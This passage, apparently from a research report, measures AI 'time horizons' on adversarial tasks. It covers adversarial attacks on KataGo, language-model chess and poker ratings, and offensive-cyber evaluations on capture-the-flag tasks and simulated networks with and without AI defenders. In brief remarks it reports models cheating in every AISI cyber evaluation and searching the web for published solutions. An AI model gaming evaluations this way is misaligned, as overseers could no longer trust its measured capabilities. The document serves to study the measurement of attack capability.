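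The attack on KataGo also worked on other superhuman Go programs without any further training. Human experts could learn it and then consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. So a program that would have a very long time horizon by Besiroglu's reasoning can still lose to a person who has learned the attack.

Wang and colleagues found that the core vulnerability remained even in versions of KataGo that had been trained against the attack, so this training gave at best partial protection. The result is important for adversarial tasks in general because it shows that Go programs had improved enormously in typical play without becoming safe against someone who is looking for a weakness.

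This evidence comes from only one game, Go, and the attackers had the unusual advantage of practising repeatedly against a KataGo that did not change. Human negotiators can rarely practise this way against a counterpart, but people who want to exploit a released AI model often can, because every copy behaves in much the same way. A clean measurement of time horizons requires an opponent that starts each game with no memory of earlier ones, so it would miss this kind of attack.

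### How general language models play chess

KataGo and Deep Blue are specialised programs, whereas the software trend describes general language models. Much of the evidence on how these models play comes from Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle opened in August 2025. According to an announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, language models played games "not very well atm". OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition, a knockout between eight models, according to the chess news site Chessdom. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that a knockout has too few games to rank the players reliably, so the leaderboard uses results from a much larger all-play-all competition.

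In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the position and all earlier moves as text at each turn. It gets no list of legal moves and cannot use a chess engine. If it proposes an illegal move, it receives a prompt to try again that doesn't explain the error, and it loses the game on its fourth illegal attempt in one turn. Each pair of models played 40 games, with each model playing white in half of them.

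Some of the weaker models had trouble following the rules. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries to finish a game, and often more than ten. Only about 10% to 20% of the retries in such games came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised standard openings and became confused as the positions grew more complicated. Leaving the king in check was a common error.

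Evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish showed a similar pattern among legal moves. The models were roughly level after the opening, then the stronger ones gradually pulled ahead. Starting the games from 20 different popular openings hardly changed the ranking, so the best models were not relying on one favourite opening. These results fit the idea that errors have more time to do damage in a longer contest. But the models all came from a single period, so the results cannot show whether that damage slows the growth of time horizons.

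### Progress across successive models

A later dataset covers more generations of models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for 39 models at chess, with games up to November 2026, and for 28 at poker, with games up to early October. Each model version keeps fixed weights, so the older models are opponents of constant strength, which is one of the main conditions for measuring growth against an adversary. The dataset does not include human task times.

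The table shows some of the successive models from three developers. In each game, Plomecka and colleagues set the weakest model's rating to zero.

| Developer | Model | Chess Elo | Poker Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 931 | 333 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 831 | 363 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 893 | 312 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 1,245 | 412 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 1,437 | 439 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 313 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 352 |
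| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 622 | 311 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 693 | 375 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,315 | not rated |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1,215 | 297 |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,343 | 0 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,459 | 353 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 | not rated |

Chess ratings have risen a lot. o3 won the August 2025 exhibition and now ranks 17th of the 39 models. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the second-highest rating in the February 2026 results, and Gemini 4 Carbon is now rated 433 points above it, which gives Carbon an expected score of 92% against it. Comparisons with the newest models are somewhat indirect because Game Arena retired o3 and five others in early October 2026. Some pairs therefore never met, and their relative ratings depend on results against common opponents.

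Fewer illegal moves cannot explain all of the growth, because GPT-5.2 typically needed well under one retry per game and is still 606 points below GPT-6 Astra. The improvement also did not require longer reasoning. GPT-6 Astra used about 6,700 tokens (pieces of text a few characters long) per turn, compared with o3's 19,600.

The growth was uneven, though. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both have lower chess ratings than the older o3, and most of OpenAI's improvement came with later models. Anthropic's models started much lower and improved much more. A trend drawn through any one developer's models would depend heavily on which model it started with.

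GPT-6 Astra came out about 17 months after o3 and has a rating 506 points higher. If each doubling of a person's thinking time were worth 104 points, the time horizon would have doubled 4.9 times, or once every three and a half months. This is close to the recent pace on software, but the agreement means little because the result depends heavily on the assumed gain per doubling. At 50 points the horizon would have doubled every 1.7 months, and at 200 points every 6.7 months. Choosing between these figures would require measuring how much skilled people gain from extra thinking time at the level at which the models play.

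Still, models' chess ratings rose by hundreds of points against opponents that responded to every move, which is evidence that models can keep improving when they face an opponent. But chess is a favourable case because the rules never change, the whole board is visible, and a huge number of recorded games are available in books and online.

### Poker and the effect of luck

Poker removes one of those advantages by hiding the opponent's cards. Game Arena uses two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which a player can bet all their chips at any time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues divided play into matches of 100 hands and repeated each match with the same cards but the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. The harness revealed both players' cards after each hand, and each model could read the full history of the match, so that it could adapt to its opponent's habits.

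In the February results, covering 900,000 hands, GPT-5.2 won an average of 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model at chess, lost 15.2. It was too cautious, folding 44% of the time when it had posted the big blind and its opponent opened with a raise. GPT-5 mini was too aggressive, raising with nearly every hand when it acted first, and it lost 94.9.

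Among later models too, strength at one game does not guarantee strength at another. Gemini 3.5 Flash is sixth at chess and last at poker. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal overall ratings across Game Arena's ten games, but Opus 5 did better at every board game except chess, while Sol won their poker matches by 118 to 82. A growth rate estimated from one adversarial game may therefore not hold for adversarial tasks in general.

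From o3 to GPT-6 Astra, ratings rose by much less at poker (106 points) than at chess (506 points). Hidden information may slow progress at poker, but luck could account for much of the difference, because a weaker player with good cards often wins a short match.

A lead of 106 Elo points gives the stronger player about a 65% chance of winning a 100-hand poker match. By a rough calculation, the same average advantage per hand would give about an 89% chance over 1,000 hands, because luck evens out more in a longer match. That corresponds to a lead of around 360 points, although neither player has improved. Elo points therefore can't be compared directly between chess and poker, and the smaller rise at poker does not establish slower growth.

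The same calculation shows another problem with basing a time horizon on the length of a contest. On software tasks, success falls as the task gets longer, but in poker a longer match favors the stronger player. A model that is better than its opponent would therefore have a negative slope β, which would imply that short matches are harder for it than long ones.

The poker results are also less steady than the chess results. GPT-5.4 is rated below o3, and Claude Opus 4.8 is rated below Opus 4.6, both by more than the statistical uncertainty. Still, OpenAI's best rating rose from 333 for o3 to 363 for GPT-5.2, 412 for GPT-5.5 and 439 for GPT-6 Astra. So models are improving at poker too, but the data are not good enough to tell whether they are improving more slowly than on software.

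### The distance from specialised engines

In August 2025, Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* described language models as "still far from" the level of the leading computer chess championship and reported that Stockfish had passed 3,700 Elo. That figure can't be compared directly with Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 1,648, which measures only the distance from the weakest language model in its pool.

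A proper comparison between language models and specialised game programs needs games between them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe a calibration in which models play Stockfish at several reduced skill levels, but warn that it is less reliable for models whose strength falls outside that range. Poker ratings have the same limitation, because winning money from other language models does not show how a model would do against Libratus.

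Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, notes that Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second, while language models rely on recognising patterns to narrow down the moves they consider. Kelly reports a significant improvement from the Gemini 2.5 models to Gemini 3, but matching Stockfish is much harder than beating an earlier language model.

Game Arena's ban on tools affects the results because a language model that could run Stockfish would play at Stockfish's strength. Its chess horizon could jump from hours to years without any improvement in its own strategic reasoning. METR's software tasks do allow tools, so a fair comparison would require deciding whether a chess engine counts as one. The question hardly arises for a company in a price war, because nobody has built a comparable engine for price wars.

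## Hacking tasks with no defender

Of the tasks for which researchers have measured time horizons across several generations of models, hacking is the closest to an adversarial strategic task. The attacker has to find something the target's builder overlooked, and the builder was often trying to keep intruders out. A break-in can also take a long series of steps, and the attacker may not learn until late in the series whether the early ones helped.

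In most of these tests, though, nobody responds to the attack. The builder finishes the target before the model starts, and no one notices a failed attempt, repairs the weakness or disconnects the intruder. A model can repeat a mistake many times without penalty. The lack of a defender suits METR's formula, which requires tasks of constant difficulty. But it also means the tests measure how models handle obstacles a person designed in advance, without measuring how they would handle a person who responds during the attack.

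Many of the tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. A program can check the flag immediately, so these tasks are verifiable, like most of the software tasks in METR's suite.

### A six-minute horizon in 2025

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a software engineer's hobby project, is the earliest of the three main series. It applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, with 362 tasks in total, test short commands that take an expert from a second to a few minutes. The other three are sets of capture-the-flag challenges, which range from exercises for school students to a problem that took the first successful team 25 hours.

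Peters found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019, reaching six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of 110 minutes for o3 on software, about 18 times as long.

Much of the gap may come from human times that are too short. Peters had real contestants' times for only the 40 tasks in the hardest benchmark, and those were "first blood" times, or how long the fastest team took. A typical expert working alone would need longer. Peters used these times as anchors when he estimated the rest with help from an AI model. When a reader objected that first-blood times are not typical, Peters agreed that they could be a significant reason for the low horizons.

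Peters also suggests that the gap may come partly from hacking itself, which often requires long exploration with little feedback and where one incorrect step can ruin an attempt, whereas a programmer can usually debug. Contests against an opponent have both features, so it would be useful to know how much of the gap they explain, but his data can't separate their effect from errors in the human times.

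The five-month doubling time is less well supported than the six-minute horizon. Extrapolating back from June 2025 at that rate gives GPT-2, released in November 2019, a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, shorter than any task in the set. Peters also assumed, reasonably, that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would fail every capture-the-flag challenge, and scored them zero without running them. He tested no models released between March 2022 and June 2024, so the first half of the trend is based on three weak models.

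### Lyptus Research's estimate with professionals

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a larger study in 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that it covers Peters's five benchmarks and two more, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use vulnerabilities in real software. Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, had earlier planned to add the same two benchmarks and pay a security expert for time estimates. The two series overlap a lot, so they aren't independent evidence.

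The Lyptus study has better estimates of human completion times, because ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate them for 291 tasks. It found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The horizons of GPT-5.3 Codex (3.1 hours) and Claude Opus 4.6 (3.2 hours) were both above the trend.

The doubling time since 2019 is almost twice as long as the one Peters found. The studies disagree most about the oldest models. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-2 had a horizon of 30 seconds in the Lyptus study, which is about 900 times the value that Peters's trend implies. The gap is smaller for newer models. Extrapolating back from three hours at the Lyptus pace gives the best model of June 2025 a horizon of about an hour, roughly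 ten times Peters's six minutes.

Using new human completion times or treating weak models differently can therefore change the estimated growth rate of time horizons as well as their level. The figure for models since 2024 is more reliable than either long-run figure because it doesn't depend on what GPT-2 could do in 2019.

### The UK AI Security Institute's series

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures horizons on its own suite of self-contained hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports human experts' times for more than a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon, with models limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If its slope β was 0.6, its 50% horizon would be about 80 minutes.

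In November 2025, AISI estimated that both horizons were doubling every eight months. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published the estimate the following month in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which also reports that the success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.

By February 2026, AISI had revised its estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At this pace, a horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the old pace. Leaving out any one model moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the faster trend.

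Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than expected from either trend. AISI says it is unclear whether their results are an isolated jump or the start of faster growth, and its task suite is too easy to tell which. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

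Mythos Preview failed none of the longest tasks, so its horizon could be 20 hours or 200. The lengths of the six longest tasks are also based on few human completion times. It is therefore fairly clear that the two models beat the trend, but unclear by how much.

Cheating is another reason for caution. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Peters had several times caught models searching the web for published solutions, until he restricted their network access. Successful cheating makes a horizon look too long, and it also makes growth look too fast if newer models are better at finding shortcuts. Solutions in training data have a similar effect, since newer models have had more chance to learn from them.

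A live competition largely avoids that problem because nobody has published the solutions yet. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a March 2025 contest for which 8,129 human teams registered. The best AI agent finished in the top 10% of them, or the top 21% of the teams that solved at least one challenge. This is evidence that models were already fairly good at hacking in early 2025, but we can't estimate a growth rate from a single contest.

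### How token budgets change the trend

AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate horizons. But the limit means the series understates what models can do, and the newest ones most, because they make better use of extra tokens. Older models tend to get stuck early, so extra tokens would help them little.

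In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's token budget from two million to ten million increased its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the rate the study found.

The extra tokens may not explain all of the increase. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, the longer horizon comes from rerunning the tasks the model failed, so the model got a second attempt at them as well as a larger token budget. If the two attempts were independent and the slope β was 0.6, a second attempt alone would lengthen the horizon from 3.1 to about 8.6 hours.

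Repeated attempts are unlikely to be independent, since models often fail the same task repeatedly. On METR's suite, GPT-5 succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If GPT-5.3 Codex behaved the same way at hacking, a second attempt would lengthen its horizon to only about 4.6 hours, and the larger budget would account for most of the remaining increase.

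A fixed budget can also make growth look slower than it is. At one doubling every 5.7 months, a horizon doubles 4.2 times in two years. If the larger budget gives the newest model 1.2 to 1.8 extra doublings and does nothing for models from two years earlier, the doubling time would fall to 4.0–4.4 months. This is only a rough calculation from one model's reruns, but AISI also found that raising the limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

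### Hacking compared with software

The table compares each hacking estimate with METR's doubling time for software over a similar period. The first three rows use 50% horizons and the last uses 80% horizons.

| Study | Models | Hacking | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | About 5 months | About 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 6.4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.9 months |
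| AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 4.2 months |

Estimates of how fast hacking horizons grow range from somewhat faster than software horizons to about half as fast. AISI's comparison is the best matched because AISI calculated the software figure itself, for 80% horizons from o1-preview onwards, though its choice of models differs slightly from METR's. The half-month gap in doubling time is smaller than the change from leaving out a single model, so AISI's data give no good reason to think hacking horizons grow more slowly.

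The Lyptus figures suggest slower growth in hacking than in software, but part of the difference may come from the two-million-token budget. The software rate is also uncertain. METR's data give a doubling time of 2.9 months for 50% horizons since 2024 and 4.2 months for 80% horizons over most of the same period. If the 2.9-month figure is right, hacking horizons are growing much more slowly than software horizons even after adjusting for the token budget, whereas with the 4.2-month figure the adjustment removes almost the whole gap.

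The best comparison of horizon lengths uses Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon was 3.2 hours on the Lyptus hacking tasks and, very roughly, 12 hours on METR's software tasks, so its hacking horizon is about two doublings shorter. A larger token budget could close most of that gap, if Opus 4.6 gains as much from one as GPT-5.3 Codex did.

Peters's six-minute hacking horizon in 2025 was 18 times shorter than o3's horizon on software. Hacking may have been catching up, or the gap may look narrower only because Peters and Lyptus Research used different human completion times.

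Hacking horizons seem to be shorter than software horizons and to be growing at a similar rate or somewhat more slowly. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth on software mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, all of which hacking also requires. Deliberate obstacles and fragile chains of steps have therefore not stopped horizons from growing quickly. If horizons on adversarial tasks turn out to grow much more slowly, the likelier causes are an opponent who reacts and feedback that takes far longer to arrive.

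### Simulated networks without defenders

Capture-the-flag challenges are becoming too easy to be much more use as tests of AI hacking ability. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused challenges from an earlier study at the research organisation RAND in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Human participants had almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours and help from August 2025 chatbots. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, later solved each challenge in under an hour with little guidance, at a total cost of less than $20. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests now need active defenders.

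AISI's cyber ranges are a step in that direction. Each is a simulated network in which a model starts with some access and must carry out a long attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, while "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system and has seven. AISI says that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models are not penalized for setting off alerts.

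In an AISI paper summarised in *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), the average number of steps models completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 to 9.8 over about 18 months of model releases, with a budget of ten million tokens. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of a plateau. With 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps in its best run.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of The Last Ones range and finished it in three of ten attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A newer version finished it in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

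AISI didn't calculate horizons from its ranges because it had only two. Results on The Last Ones show how uncertain a horizon based on a single range would be. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours for it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. With a slope of 0.6, the newer Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts imply a 50% horizon of about 32 hours. But six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, which corresponds to horizons from 6 to 200 hours, even without allowing for error in the 20-hour estimate.

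In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building the range and chose not to plant a route to the goal. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

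Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range was easier than AISI had intended because a setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the computers had automated protection but that no person or AI responded to the attack.

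GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. At the same price per token, the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows in its horizon series would cost about $6. A serious attacker could easily afford more, so horizons measured at that limit are a poor guide to what models can do with a realistic budget.

The jump from no successes to success in every completed run looks like enormous growth. AISI, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, called the progress since April 2026 "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow. On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6, going from 10% to 90% success takes 7.3 doublings of the time horizon, or about two and a half years at one doubling every 4.2 months, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out in the same year.

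But that calculation would exaggerate the growth, because METR's curve describes an average over many tasks. On a single task, a model often fails every time or succeeds every time, so a modest improvement can take it from the first to the second.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a less dramatic improvement between the same two models on a wider set of tests, which involve finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

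These scores show rapid improvement, but they are hard to convert into a time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The difficulty labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models, so they are a poor substitute for human completion times.

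## Networks with an active defender

AI models can now take over simulated company networks that nobody defends. A few research groups have added a defender, usually another AI model, that secures the network, watches for intruders and tries to shut them out. Attackers mostly do worse against these defenders, but nearly all of the experiments used a single attacking model, so they can't show how fast models are improving against a defender.

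### The same networks with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It had Claude Opus 4.6 attack four networks, first alone and then against an AI defender. The attacker began with an entry point and had to discover the rest of the network itself. The defender was either a second copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from the security company Alias Robotics.

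Two of the networks, with 6 and 30 machines, come from MHBench, an open-source test platform. The attacker had an hour to collect flags from them. The researchers tried putting one defender on a single important machine, a separate defender on every machine, and one central defender in control of all the machines.

The other two networks are professional training exercises from the company CYBER RANGES. One imitates a technology company, and the other is a military intelligence exercise involving a healthcare provider and a government agency. Attacks on these networks had no fixed time limit, and success meant gaining full control of machines rather than finding flags. The defender had administrator access to the network and a 30-minute head start.

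| Network | No defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 with one machine protected, none with all protected |
| MHBench, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 with one machine protected, none with all protected |
| Enterprise | 6 and 11 of 13 machines, in two sessions | 6 of 13 against Opus 4.6, 11 of 13 against alias2-mini |
| Military | 16 machines, after about 48 hours in total | None of 15 against either defender, after 5 to 7 hours |

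Across these tests and some other undefended ones, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give attack success rates of 41–100% without a defender and 0–55% with one. They report that the most effective defence reduced success from 100% to 0% on both MHBench networks. When Opus 4.6 defended the enterprise network, the attack took 12 hours instead of 4 and reached 6 machines instead of 11. The attacker still won, because it gained control of the accounts for the whole network.

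### Problems with the headline figures

Several of the defended results are above 55%. The attacker captured 67% of the flags on the small MHBench network and up to 70% on the large one when only one machine had a defender, and it took 85% of the enterprise machines when alias2-mini was defending. The 55% figure seems to be the ratio of the six enterprise machines the attacker took when Opus 4.6 was defending to the eleven it took with no defender. Even without a defender, the attacker did not reach 100% on the large MHBench network, where it captured 20 of 30 flags.

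The 45% reduction depends on which undefended session is the baseline. Workstation crashes disrupted the other undefended session, in which the attacker took six machines, the same number it took against the Opus 4.6 defender.

On the military network, the attacker had much less time when there was a defender. It needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the undefended network, whereas the researchers stopped the defended runs after five to seven hours because the attacker was making no progress. The shortest undefended session lasted just over four hours and ended with three machines compromised. Comparing three machines with none is fairer than comparing sixteen with none, and the difference is much smaller.

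The study has 20 defended setups, and each appears to have been run only once. Results vary between runs even when the defender makes no difference. With one employee's machine protected, the attacker once captured 21 flags on the large MHBench network, one more than with no defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the variation calls for statistical evaluation rather than single runs.

The defenders' complete victories on MHBench are more convincing, because the attacker captured no flags in any of the eight runs where every machine had protection. But the defenders on the large network won by making every server unreachable, which would also halt a real company's business. These runs had no penalty for interrupting normal service, so they overstate how well a practical defence would work.

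The defender's advantages in the CYBER RANGES exercises are partly realistic, since a security team knows its own network and can prepare. However, a real team can't rule out that an intruder is already inside. The attacker was also noisy, even though it was instructed to be stealthy, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think this made detection look easier than it would be against a careful opponent.

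The researchers have a commercial interest in the results, though they declare no competing interests. Many work for Alias Robotics, which makes one of the defending models, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which sells the exercises. That doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent replication would be valuable, especially as the headline figures favour the defenders more than the individual results do.

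### Twenty more attacks on the two larger networks

In a June 2026 follow-up, *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reused the enterprise and military networks. They told Opus 4.6 to imitate five known hacking groups, such as North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each imitation attacked each network twice, once against an Opus 4.6 defender and once against alias2-mini, for a total of 20 runs of about five and a half hours each.

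All ten attacks on the enterprise network ended in compromise, and all ten on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The choice of defender affected the damage but not who won. Attackers took over an average of 4.6 enterprise machines when Opus 4.6 defended the network and 9.8 when alias2-mini did.

The split between the networks is too consistent to be chance, but it doesn't show that a defender caused it. The enterprise network was much easier to attack even without a defender. An unopposed attacker took it over in about four hours, but gained control of only three machines on the military network in a similar time. Most of the military attacks might therefore have failed within five and a half hours even without a defender. The follow-up had no undefended runs to check this, and Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network decided the outcome.

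The two networks also had slightly different standards of success. Under the researchers' rule, an attacker won if it took at least three machines or gained control of the network's accounts, and lost if it took one machine or none. Two attacks ended with two machines taken, which the rule doesn't cover. The researchers counted the one on the enterprise network as a win for the attacker and the one on the military network as a loss, partly because that attacker had broken through only after the defender's session ended.

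The defender's reactions seemed to matter little, which is the most interesting result for adversarial tasks in general. On the enterprise network, the attacker that was detected fastest, after eight minutes, still went on to take 12 machines, the most in any run. Balassone and colleagues identify replacing preset passwords before the attack as the decisive defensive step. Similarly, in the MHBench runs, the central defender secured the small network within minutes, while an attacker facing no defender needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag.

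The earlier experiments on the military network suggest the same thing. The Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker then tried for six hours to get back in and failed. This is the clearest example of a successful response, but alias2-mini also lost no machines on the same network, even though it never noticed the attack.

Securing a network in advance makes it harder to attack, but does not necessarily mean the attacker faces an adaptive opponent. Measuring the effect of adaptation would require comparing a defender that only prepares with one that also responds during the attack, which neither study did.

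### Contests where both sides attack and defend

In attack-and-defence contests, each team protects its own machine while trying to break into the other team's identical machine. For *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such matches of 15 minutes each, with Claude Sonnet 4 as both attacker and defender on each team. Each match had two teams, so there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

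Defenders repaired at least one weakness in 54.3% of attempts, while attackers broke in 28.3% of the time, a statistically significant difference. The defenders' advantage disappeared when they also had to keep every service running, because only 23.9% of defences met both requirements. Requiring them to prevent all intrusions as well reduced the figure to 15.2%. This drop is a good reason to doubt claims of defensive success that don't account for whether the network still works.

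When services had to stay up, the attackers' success rate was 4 percentage points higher than the defenders'. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14 points lower to 22 points higher, so either side could still have had a substantial advantage.

An attack could also fail without the defence succeeding, so the two rates don't measure opposite outcomes. Attackers failed to break in on 33 of 46 attempts, but only seven attempts counted as complete defences, because the defender also had to make a repair and keep the service running without interruption. More than half of the matches ended in a draw, and people sometimes had to redirect models that got stuck.

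Similarly, attacks rarely succeeded in the model-against-model matches in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), where a model called alias1 played GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines. This isn't independent confirmation, because the paper's lead author, María Sanz-Gómez, also worked on *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. The matches also lasted only 20 minutes, so it is hard to tell whether the defender stopped the attacker or time ran out.

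### Changing the strength of the defender

*ZERO-APT* (2026) has many more runs. It tests each of four attack systems 100 times against each of three strengths of AI defender, with 20 runs in each of five scenarios. The weakest defender correctly detected 3.3% of attacks, the middle one 31.4% and the strongest 49.1%. Attack success fell as detection improved, so the defenders affected the outcome through more than random alarms.

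Against the weakest defender, the paper's own attack system and Anthropic's Claude Code both succeeded in 94% of runs. Against the two stronger defenders, Claude Code succeeded less often than the paper's system, by 14 and 15 percentage points. This could mean that attackers with the same ability on easy targets lose different amounts of ability when a capable opponent responds. If so, a defender would reduce some models' time horizons by more doublings than others'.

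But a constant penalty could produce the same pattern, because differences in ability barely change success rates near 100%. On a logistic curve, a 14-point gap around 50% corresponds to a gap between 94% and 90%, and 100 runs per attacker are too few to detect the smaller gap reliably. A better test would make the weakest defender strong enough that both attackers often fail, then measure whether the gap between them changes against stronger defenders.

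### Converting a drop in success into doublings

METR's formula offers a rough way to compare the penalty from a defender with the pace of AI progress. If the success rate is p₁ without a defender and p₂ with one, the defender has the same effect as shortening the horizon by

(ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))) / β

doublings. Suppose a defender reduces success from 90% to 50%. Odds of 90% are nine to one, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2, while the logarithm of even odds is zero. With a slope β of 0.6, the loss is 2.2 / 0.6, or about 3.7 doublings. The defended network is then as hard as an undefended one that would take people 13 times as long.

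AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizons on software have doubled every four months since late 2024 if Mythos Preview is included. At that pace, 3.7 doublings take about 15 months. The next table gives the result for other drops from 90%:

| Success with a defender | Doublings lost | Horizon shorter by a factor of | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 3.7 | 13 | 15 |
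| 10% | 7.3 | 160 | 29 |
| 1% | 11.3 | 2,600 | 45 |
| 0% | No finite value | No finite value | No finite value |

The last column assumes that attackers keep improving at that pace while the defender stays the same. If the defender improves too, the attackers will take longer to recover the loss, and may never do so.

A fall to 0% can't be converted into a finite number of doublings, because the curve never reaches 0%, however long the task. It never reaches 100% either, so a fall from 100% to 0%, as on the small MHBench network, is undefined at both ends. Success may still be possible when none is observed, since ten independent runs without a success are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. A fall from 90% to 31% or less is a loss of at least five doublings, with no upper limit. After a single failed run, the true success rate could even be above 90%.

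Counting flags instead of runs doesn't solve this problem. If a central defender blocks access to all 30 machines, the attacker loses every flag for the same reason, so the 30 lost flags are one failed attack rather than 30 independent failures.

The estimated penalty from adding a defender also depends on how success is measured. On the enterprise network, a pass-or-fail score shows no penalty, because the attacker won both its better undefended session and its session against Opus 4.6. But the attack took 2.9 times as long against the defender, which is 1.5 doublings of the model's running time. If the share of machines taken is treated as a success rate, the fall from 11 of 13 to 6 of 13 converts to 3.1 doublings. None of these figures is a measurement of a time horizon, because there are no human completion times for the defended networks.

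The slope β is also uncertain. The value of 0.6 comes from software tasks, and success against a defender may fall more steeply with length, because a longer attack gives the defender more time to notice it. Success falls from 90% to 50% over 1.8 doublings of task length if the slope is 1.2, or about seven months of progress, and over 7.3 doublings if it is 0.3, or 29 months. Even for undefended hacking, AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply the reliability of the two strongest models it tested would fall on longer ones.

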